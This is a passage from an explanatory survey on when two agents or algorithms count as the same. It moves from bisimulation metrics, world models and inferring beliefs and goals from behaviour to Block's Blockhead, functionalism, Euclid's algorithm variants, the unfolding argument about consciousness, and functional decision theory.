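| Fixed policy, "go to the food" | What this policy obtains in each state | 0 |

The lax metric treats mirror images as the same situation. Under the fixed-policy metric, distances depend on the agent's policy. Two junctions that are equally good for an agent that goes to the food are as different as possible for one that always turns left. The fixed-policy metric still compares two states under one policy rather than comparing two policies.

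Zurek and colleagues extend these metrics to problems without discounting, where the recursive formula may no longer have a unique solution. If two states always return to themselves with the same reward, the formula reduces to d = d, which every number satisfies. They therefore define the distance as the value of a game, like the game between attacker and defender for ordinary bisimulation. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. A matcher picks an action in the other state and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger earns the difference in rewards, and play continues from the new pair. For the two identical loops, the challenger earns nothing, so the distance is 0. If the rewards differ by 1, the challenger can earn 1 on every turn, so the distance is infinite.

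### Environments that an agent cannot tell apart

An agent in a Markov decision process sees the current state. Most agents see less than the full state, so it matters whether we compare states or observations. Castro and Panangaden show in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the relationship between bisimulation and a form of trace equivalence depends on how much the agent can observe and what it observes.

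In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) want to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents before deployment. Such a simulation only has to include what could make a difference to the agent. They define an interface as the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions, and a world model as any process with hidden states that produces those probabilities. If two world models produce the same interface, no agent can tell them apart, however capable.

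One example is a robot with a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. A simulation that tracks the order of the cards needs 13! states, or about 6.2 billion. If six cards are red and seven are black, a simulation that tracks only the colour pattern needs 1,716. Two orders with the same colour pattern are bisimilar, because they show the same top colour, moving the top card leaves them with matching patterns, and shuffling makes every pattern equally likely. The robot therefore could not tell which simulation it was in.

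Rosas and colleagues go further and claim that the robot needs to track only how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes about 13² states. Those counts are enough to predict the next colour during the first pass through the deck, but after that the colours repeat in the same order. The histories "red, black" and "black, red" have the same counts but lead to different predictions on later passes, so the best predictor must also remember the order.

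Merging bisimilar states doesn't always produce the smallest world model. In the earlier example of random choices made early or late, the state that prints "x" or "y" with equal probability isn't bisimilar to the state that always prints "x" or the state that always prints "y". But a simulation that contains all three doesn't need the first, because it can toss a coin and enter one of the other two. Rosas and colleagues show how to remove every such redundancy if the model may use negative "probabilities". Models that look identical to the agent can still differ in how useful they are to testers. The smaller model gives the right probabilities for outcomes, but nobody can run it by drawing its hidden states at random, and its states have no clear meaning. Testers may also want a model that can run backwards, so they can trace a bad outcome to its origin, but such a model is impossible for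 some interfaces.

One world model, the ε-transducer, has a special status. It treats two histories as the same state whenever they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under all future actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that it is the smallest model whose states contain only information from the past. Every other such model turns into it once we merge its bisimilar states. Two agents that both predict their interface perfectly must therefore keep the same distinctions between histories, though they may keep others too. This constrains their internals, but it depends on perfect prediction, and agents can succeed without that, as the rule agent does when it finds food on every trial without predicting anything.

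The argument also works with the roles exchanged, because an experimenter who can only send observations to an agent and record its actions is in the same position as the agent in the vat.

### A robot that is never surprised

Engineers and neuroscientists have often claimed that a system that copes well with its environment must contain a model of that environment. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this claim for deterministic systems. The robot in the paper has internal states that it updates with each motor command and sensor reading. It counts as surprised if two sequences of commands from the same starting point leave it in the same internal state but give it different sensor readings, because its internal state was then not enough to predict what it would sense.

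Their theorem is that a robot is never surprised exactly when its internal states are bisimilar to the states of the environment. As printed, the theorem assumes that every combination of environment state and internal state can be reached from every other. A robot that is never surprised could meet that condition only if every place gave the same reading. The proof needs only that the robot can reach each of its internal states from its starting point.

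A ring of four rooms, coloured red, blue, red and blue, shows what bisimilarity leaves open. The robot has one command, "move to the next room", and it senses the colour. Three quite different memories all protect it from surprise:

- A two-state memory that alternates between "red" and "blue".
- A four-state memory that counts the rooms and starts again after the fourth.
- A complete log of every command so far, which has infinitely many possible states.

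All three memories are bisimilar to the ring, but only the four-state memory is isomorphic to it, meaning that its states correspond one to one with the rooms and change in step with them. The memories also respond differently to interventions. Moving the counter ahead by two rooms changes none of the robot's predictions, and the only corresponding intervention on the two-state memory is to do nothing.

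Weinstein and colleagues show that isomorphism does follow if the robot merges as many histories as it can without being surprised and no two states of the environment are bisimilar. The coloured ring fails the second condition because its two red rooms are bisimilar, so the robot's smallest memory has two states. If we remove the colours and put a bell in one room, the rooms differ in how many moves away the bell is, and the smallest memory has four states. They also prove that one place with a unique sensor reading is enough to ensure that no two states are bisimilar, provided the robot can get from any place to any other and the same command never takes it from two different places to the same place. The robot's own body could supply that reading, for instance through a joint that registers one particular position.

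The result describes what a successful robot would contain but gives no method for building one, because the merging takes place on an infinite tree of command sequences. It also covers every command sequence the robot could carry out, including those it doesn't choose. In the maze, an agent that has one internal state and always goes left will always find food. Under this definition it can still be surprised, because going right would have left it in the same internal state with a different observation.

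### Reading beliefs from behaviour

Under strong assumptions, we can infer much of what an agent has learned from its policy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query its policy on those goals can work out the probabilities that govern its environment.

The method estimates probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pulls, or press a red button and then have the door open more than k times. A perfect agent presses the button for the more likely result. As we raise k from 0, it presses red up to k = 69 and green from k = 70 on, so we can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. With only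 ten pulls, we could estimate the probability only in steps of ten percentage points, so goals that take longer give more precise estimates.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, the transition probabilities don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's chance of success must also be within a fixed fraction of the best possible for every goal in the family. An agent that is good only at goals it can reach in one step may reveal almost nothing about the transition probabilities, since it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

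These assumptions help explain why the taxi-route models that Vafa and colleagues tested could find shortest routes without a coherent map of Manhattan. The models accepted only one kind of goal, a destination, and did badly after detours, whereas the theorem requires competence across a much larger family of goals.

The procedure uses only the policy, so it recovers the same model from any two agents with the same policy, even if one computes its answers from stored probabilities and the other looks them up in an enormous table of goals and actions. "Contains a world model" here means that the policy determines one. Interventions are needed to test whether some part of the agent represents the door's 70% probability, so that overwriting it would change the agent's choices in the expected way.

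In practice, people usually watch an agent in a few environments and want to predict what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent acts on a model of the world, and derive bounds on what it might do in environments where nobody has observed it. They present these bounds as a theoretical limit on predictions from behaviour alone.

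The maze example shows why such limits exist even when we know the goal. Suppose a lamp always hangs above the food, which also has a smell. One agent expects food wherever the lamp is, and another expects it wherever the smell is. Both want food and find it every time. If someone moves the lamp to the empty arm, the first agent follows the lamp and the second follows the smell. As with the coloured digits, more data from the original maze wouldn't reveal which cue an agent uses.

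### Reading goals from behaviour

Goals are harder to recover than beliefs because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A policy that is optimal for some reward is also optimal for five times that reward. If the reward is 0 everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the one we observed.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, produces less obvious cases. We assign each state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Suppose the junction of the maze has Φ = 0, each arm has Φ = 2, and γ is 0.9. Entering an arm then adds 1.8 to the reward, and going back to the junction subtracts 2. If the agent goes back on the next step, discounting reduces that 2 to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the two changes cancel. Over an endless run, all the extra terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state, which doesn't depend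 on what the agent does. An agent rewarded only for finding food therefore has the same optimal policies as one that is also rewarded for entering arms and penalized for leaving them in this way.

Changing the environment resolves only some of these ambiguities. An agent rewarded for food and an agent rewarded for going left behave alike until the food moves. But the shaping terms cancel wherever the food is and however the passages connect, so no rearrangement of the maze will reveal them. A monitor that reads the agent's stored estimate of how good each position is would still get different numbers for two reward functions that differ only in their shaping terms, even though the agent's choices are the same.

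All of this assumes that the agent pursues its reward well. Without that assumption, the ambiguity becomes extreme. One agent might always take the action with the highest expected reward, where food is worth +1 and everything else 0. Another might always take the action with the lowest expected reward, where food is worth −1 and everything else 0. Both go to the food, so their policies are identical even though their goals are opposite.

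### Adapting when actions have different effects

Even if behaviour doesn't settle what an agent believes or wants, it may help settle whether a system is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives a causal definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

To apply this test to the maze, we leave the food on the left and cross the passages, so that choosing "left" leads to the right arm. The rule agent keeps choosing "left" and finds no food. The predicting agent finds the arm empty, switches to choosing "right", and finds food on every later trial. Only the predicting agent qualifies by this test, although no observer of the original maze could have told the two agents apart.

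Whether two agents count as the same depends on what we include in the system. Suppose a trainer produced the rule agent by trying both rules and keeping the one that led to food. If we cross the passages before training, the same process produces an agent that goes right. The trainer and the rule agent together adapt to the effects of the action, even though the finished agent cannot on its own.

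The definition also groups together systems that work differently. The switching agent remembers only its last choice and the result, but it adapts to the crossed passages exactly as the predicting agent does. Both therefore count as agents, whether or not remembering the last trial amounts to having a belief about the next one.

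## Whether internal structure matters: the philosophical dispute

Philosophers disagree about whether two systems that always behave alike, as the switching and predicting agents do in the maze, must also share beliefs, intelligence or consciousness. Some think matching behaviour is enough. Others think the internal processes must also match, but disagree about how closely.

### Turing's test and Blockhead

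In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Turing accepted that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, so he offered the test as a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one.

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that passing the Turing test isn't sufficient for intelligence either. He first improves the test, because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room before she talked to it. Block therefore replaces the judge's verdict with a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any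 sequence of remarks. He says "capacity" because an intelligent person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has it.

Block then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he claims, no intelligence. Philosophers call it Blockhead. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, and records them all on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

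Block says Blockhead "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games are no evidence that he is clever, because all the good moves come from the grandmasters. Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced it, because it would still only search a list.

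Block calls his view psychologism. On this view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. That process needn't be human, and Block would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved as we do but reasoned by different methods. He claims only that some processes, such as searching a list of conversations, can't produce intelligence.

### Whether Blockhead could exist

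Blockhead's tape would be extremely long. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences, and assumes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. Even six sentences give 10^90, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A smaller version of the machine stores a branching tree with one reply to each remark, but 50 remarks from the judge still lead to 10^750 branches.

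*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, argues that a memorizing machine could not pass the Turing test at all. Block answers objections of this kind by saying that Blockhead only has to be logically possible. Someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly is making a claim about the concept, and one conceivable counterexample refutes it. He adds that if Blockhead is impossible, that is because of the laws of physics, which have nothing to do with what intelligence is. He also suggests ways to shrink the machine, such as restricting conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or combining a smaller tree with ELIZA's tricks.

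Block's answer works against the definition, but not against people who use the test only as evidence of intelligence. If no list of conversations could fit in the universe, a machine that does well in a long and unpredictable conversation can't be searching such a list, so we can infer something about its internals from its behaviour. But this can't show that internals are irrelevant, because the inference from behaviour to intelligence depends on ruling out one kind of internal process.

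The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding a condition to the definition, so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that this concedes his main point, because the condition concerns the internal process. The condition is also hard to state. A version of Blockhead might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough. Requiring a system to avoid the explosion altogether might exclude humans, because our own methods may also become unmanageable on long enough tasks.

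Block also describes a machine that might meet Dennett's condition. It simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. Each extra hour of conversation requires only more of the same calculation. Block believes this machine wouldn't be thinking either, but he admits that his argument is incomplete.

### Causal roles and the grain of description

Functionalists identify a mental state with its causal role, which is what causes it and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. In the simplest version, which Block describes in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), a mental state is a state of a machine whose table specifies how it responds to each input, and it doesn't matter what the machine is made of.

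A functionalist can agree that Blockhead has no mind, because no single entry on its tape plays the role that a belief plays in a person. Changing a person's belief about where they grew up changes their answers to many questions at once, whereas changing one reply on Blockhead's tape affects only the conversations that contain that reply.

Whether two systems share a causal role depends on how finely we describe their states. For example, the earlier two-bit parity machine has four states, but if we record only whether its bits are equal, its table matches the two-state machine's. If we ignore the states and compare only outputs, functionalism turns into behaviourism. But with a very fine description, no two people would share a mental state, because their brains differ in detail.

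Whether Block's Martians are equivalent to humans also depends on the grain of the comparison. Suppose that humans draw inferences directly from English sentences, while Martians first translate the sentences into an artificial language with simpler rules. The two match at a coarse grain, since both infer one belief from another, but they differ at a finer grain, since only the Martians have a state that holds the translation.

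The main objection to functionalism in Block's work is that a system could have all the right causal roles and still seem to have no mind. One example is a robot controlled by an army of people, each of whom does the job of one square in a machine table that describes you. Functionalists often reply that if a close friend turned out to be such a robot, they would still regard the friend as intelligent, because the difference would never affect the friend's behaviour. But this reply assumes that internal differences matter only if they can affect behaviour, and Block designed Blockhead to refute that assumption.

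William Lycan gave a better reply, which was that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a human brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it equally absurd that these were part of anyone's experience. Block agreed that this changes our intuitions, and replaced the army with a single person who does the whole job. Intuitions about such cases shift so easily that they are weak evidence for either side.

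Block thinks some systems with people inside them are intelligent, and that others aren't because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours. Mirroring those relations is close to being interventionally equivalent to a human being.

### Same function or same algorithm

Cognitive scientists often use David Marr's three levels to choose how finely to compare systems. The computational level describes what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes how it represents information and which steps it performs, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that perform those steps. The parity systems A and B match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. An electronic version of A and one built from wooden levers would differ only at the implementation level.

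Pylyshyn's weak equivalence is a match at the computational level, and his strong equivalence is a match at the algorithmic level. His requirement that both systems have the same basic operations matters because a single step in one system may be a long calculation in another. Even with this requirement, an algorithm can be described at many levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent. Adam is a more specific version of it, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. Two programs can therefore match at one level and differ at a more detailed one.

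The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that holds exactly when two programs express the same algorithm. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no such relation exists. One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Here are three versions, applied to 18 and 5.

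| Version | How each step works | Pairs of numbers before the output, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Subtract the smaller number from the larger | 18, 5; 13, 5; 8, 5; 5, 3; 3, 2; 2, 1; 1, 1 |
| Division | Replace the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller | 18, 5; 5, 3; 3, 2; 2, 1 |
| Nearest multiple | Replace the larger number with its distance from the nearest multiple of the smaller | 18, 5; 5, 2; 2, 1 |

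People call all three Euclid's algorithm, although Euclid described the subtraction version. There are good reasons to distinguish them. The subtraction version is slower, but a child who hasn't learned division can use it. Whether two versions differ can also depend on which operations are treated as basic. If a Turing machine stores numbers as rows of strokes on its tape, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, and the first two versions become the same program.

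Blass and colleagues discuss a relation even stricter than bisimulation, though they don't mention bisimulation itself. The stricter relation requires two programs to have the same states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving between states. They find this too strict, because people don't require two runs of "the same algorithm" to match step by step.

This objection also applies to bisimulation if the observer sees the numbers at every step, because bisimulation then separates all three versions. If the observer sees only the final answer and we ignore the steps in between, all correct programs for the greatest common divisor are bisimilar, even if they use quite different ideas. So bisimulation is either too strict or too lenient here, depending on what we observe.

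Blass and colleagues argue that the right notion of sameness depends on its purpose. Suppose one program's output is the input of another. We can store the whole intermediate result, which is fast but uses a lot of memory, or recompute each character when the second program needs it, which is slower but saves memory. Someone with strict limits on time or memory should treat these as different algorithms, but for others the difference may be an implementation detail.

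Even for a fixed person and purpose, "is the same algorithm as" may not be an equivalence relation. Suppose we sort 64 exam papers by dividing them into stacks, sorting each stack by inserting one paper at a time, and merging the sorted stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds all 64. We can go from the first to the second by raising the maximum stack size one paper at a time, in 63 steps, none of which seems to create a new algorithm. But mergesort and insertion sort are different algorithms, so the relation isn't transitive.

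One reply is that a purpose can give a sharp boundary. If we care only about how running time grows with the number of papers, any fixed limit on the size of a stack gives the same growth as mergesort, while insertion sort's average time grows with the square of that number. Blass and colleagues note that the chain of small changes starting at mergesort never reaches insertion sort if the number of papers isn't fixed. But this boundary would also group mergesort with other fast sorting methods based on different ideas, so the relation is precise but isn't the one Shore asked for.

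*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) instead defines algorithms as sets of execution traces, so two differently written programs for copying a truth value can express the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with Blass and colleagues' paper, uses a metric to measure the distance between algorithms. A metric suits the exam papers better, because 63 small distances can add up to a large one.

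Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, doubts that any definition of when two machines implement the same algorithm can be uniquely correct. A common proposal is that they do if each can simulate the other, but Dean argues that computer scientists' practice leaves open both which machines to compare and which relation to use. Identifying an algorithm with a particular machine is no better, because it would give Euclid's algorithm a definite number of states, which nobody thinks it has.

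### Unfolding a recurrent network

The same dispute arises over consciousness. Integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory both hold that consciousness depends on recurrent connections, through which a network's activity feeds back into itself. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued against all such theories, which they called causal-structure theories. Their unfolding argument has four steps:

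1. For any recurrent network, there is a feed-forward network with the same input-output behaviour.
2. Scientists rely on behaviour, including what people report, to find out whether someone is conscious.
3. The two networks would give the same reports, so no such test could distinguish them.
4. Yet according to these theories, the recurrent network may be conscious and the feed-forward one can't be.

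According to *When philosophical nuance matters*, the conclusion is that the theories are either false or outside science. He and colleagues' four-unit network and chain were a small example of such a pair.

Defenders of integrated information theory accept that such pairs exist. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which set out an earlier version of the theory, described feed-forward "zombie" systems that perform complicated functions without any experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* states that an unconscious system could perform any behaviour that a conscious one can. Block took the same position on intelligence in his Blockhead argument.

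Accepting the pairs makes the theory consistent but leaves the question about evidence unanswered. Experiments on people might support the theory, because their brains haven't been unfolded. The theory's conclusion about an unfolded network would then be an extrapolation that no report could confirm.

*When philosophical nuance matters* gives another reply, based on the grain of functionalism. The theories that Doerig and colleagues attack allow consciousness in non-biological systems, as long as these have the right abstract network structure, so the theories may be compatible with a fine-grained functionalism. Doerig and colleagues also favour functionalism, but seem to have a coarser grain in mind. If so, they are assuming part of what they need to prove, that nothing finer than the overall function matters.

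A further reply, given in *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, is that unfolded networks match the originals until someone intervenes on them, but then tend to diverge and can't repair themselves. A small example supports this, but only for some interventions. Suppose a single recurrent unit keeps the running parity of the bits it reads, replacing its value s with s XOR x for each new bit x. Unfolding it for three bits gives a chain of three units. The first copies the first bit, the second XORs that value with the second bit, and the third XORs the result with the third bit. On the bits 1, 0, 1, both systems go through the values 1, 1, 0.

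| Intervention after the second bit | Recurrent unit after the third bit | Chain's third unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Set the current value to 0 once | 1 | 1 |
| Jam the unit that holds the current value at 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we treat the recurrent unit's value at each step as a separate variable, every momentary intervention has the same effect in both systems. Geiger and colleagues note that it sometimes makes sense to unravel a feedback system over time in this way, which here produces the chain. A lasting change to a physical part affects the two systems differently, because the recurrent network reuses that part at the next step. So interventions distinguish these two systems only if our variables are physical parts. Other feed-forward counterparts, such as a table of the answers for all eight inputs, match the recurrent unit only in their outputs.

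*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* also suggests that unfolding a brain, even for a few hundred milliseconds, might require more than astronomical resources. That seems too pessimistic for a network that runs in discrete steps, since unrolling it takes only one copy of the network per step. But brains may not run in discrete steps. *Time consciousness* argues that the assumption that they do is central to the controversy, because the unfolding argument treats both systems as receiving an input at one moment and giving an output at a later one.

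### Two agents that run the same algorithm

In decision theory, what you should do may depend on whether someone else runs the same algorithm. Suppose you and a psychological twin, in separate rooms, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If you both cooperate, you each get $1,000,000. If you both defect, you each get $1,000. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

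Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because your choice can't affect your twin's, and defecting brings you an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, which recommends cooperating. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains that agents who follow it ask which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome. If the twin's choice comes from the same function, the two choices must match, for logical rather than causal reasons.

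In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that there is no real fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. The parity layer with units a, b and c illustrates the problem because it runs A's algorithm under one map and B's under another. If one twin's brain contained this layer and the other's contained A, functional decision theory would need a rule about which maps count to determine whether the twins run the same algorithm.

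One could reply that the theory needs only weak equivalence. Levinstein and Soares define dependence between agents in terms of computing the same mathematical function, which A and B do by different steps. But agreement in actual outputs isn't enough. A sign that always reads "cooperate" agrees with every agent who cooperates, yet it would have read the same if the agent had defected. The theory therefore has to consider what would happen if the function had a different output. A function's output for a given input is mathematically fixed, so this means reasoning from an impossible assumption, like 2 + 2 = 5.

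Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory's proponents admit they have no satisfactory account of them. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible assumption with an ordinary one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses to cooperate". This avoids counterpossibles, but you still have to decide which other agents are of the same kind before you can learn anything about the twin.

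Defenders could also reply that the boundary rarely has to be sharp. Let q be the probability that the twin's choice comes from the same function as yours, and suppose the twin's choice is otherwise independent of yours. Defecting gains you $1,000. Cooperating raises the probability that the twin cooperates by q, which is worth q × $1,000,000, so the theory recommends cooperating whenever q is above 0.1%. This doesn't fully answer MacAskill, because if there is no fact about whether two agents run the same function, q isn't the probability of anything unless we define it by some test, such as how often the twins respond alike to other problems.

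The dispute about decisions also involves the dispute about consciousness. Some defenders of functional decision theory argue that if someone predicts your choice by simulating you, you might be the simulation and should choose with that in mind. A critic quoted in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, finds this bizarre, because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious and the critic is. Another participant rejects this answer. The stipulation is possible only if running the same algorithm isn't enough for consciousness, and integrated information theory holds that it isn't.

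### Computational explanation as causal explanation

Geiger and colleagues ask what would still need explaining if neuroscientists could record and change every neuron in a brain. Researchers who study neural networks can already do nearly this, but they still have to work out which algorithm a network runs, so perfect experiments don't remove the philosophical question.

They answer by treating computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. Explaining an output means identifying what made a difference to it and saying what would have happened otherwise. An algorithm can be used to explain a system's output in this way if it is a causal abstraction of the system, as their definition of implementation requires. They don't try to define "algorithm" precisely, but they require every computational model to have variables and interventions. In a Turing machine, for example, the variables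 can be the cells of the tape, and an intervention holds a cell at a chosen symbol.

On this account, we can say which simpler models two programs share without needing a single relation of sameness for algorithms. If we look at the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm only after each run of subtractions by the same number, we see the pairs (5, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 1), as in the division version. The two versions match at this level but differ at a more detailed one. The nearest-multiple version goes straight from (18, 5) to (5, 2), so it doesn't fit this description, although it might share a coarser one.

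Geiger and colleagues assume that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. They acknowledge that some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny this, and they don't defend the assumption at length. They also have to decide which maps to allow, which is the problem behind Putnam's triviality argument. They propose to approach it through generalization and prediction, so that a good map helps us predict what the system will do in new cases.

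### What each position requires of a test

The positions require different evidence, and they give different verdicts even on the parity systems.

| Position | What a test has to establish | Verdict on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Both systems would give suitable outputs for any input, including inputs that nobody tries | The same |
| Block's psychologism | The outputs are suitable, and no disqualifying process, such as searching a list, produces them | A difference in method alone doesn't matter |
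| Functionalism | Their states have the same causes and effects at a stated grain | Different if h counts as a state |
| Strong equivalence | They perform the same steps, using the same basic operations | Different |
| Integrated information theory | Their physical parts have the same causal structure | Neither is conscious if built as a feed-forward system |
| Functional decision theory | Their outputs depend on the same function | The same |
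| Causal abstraction | Matched interventions agree with a shared simpler model, under a permitted map | Depends on the model and the map |

The positions also differ over what to do when a test finds an internal difference. A functionalist may decide that the description was too detailed and repeat the test with a less detailed one. A defender of integrated information theory can't do this so freely, because a difference in how the parts are connected may mean that one system is conscious and the other isn't.
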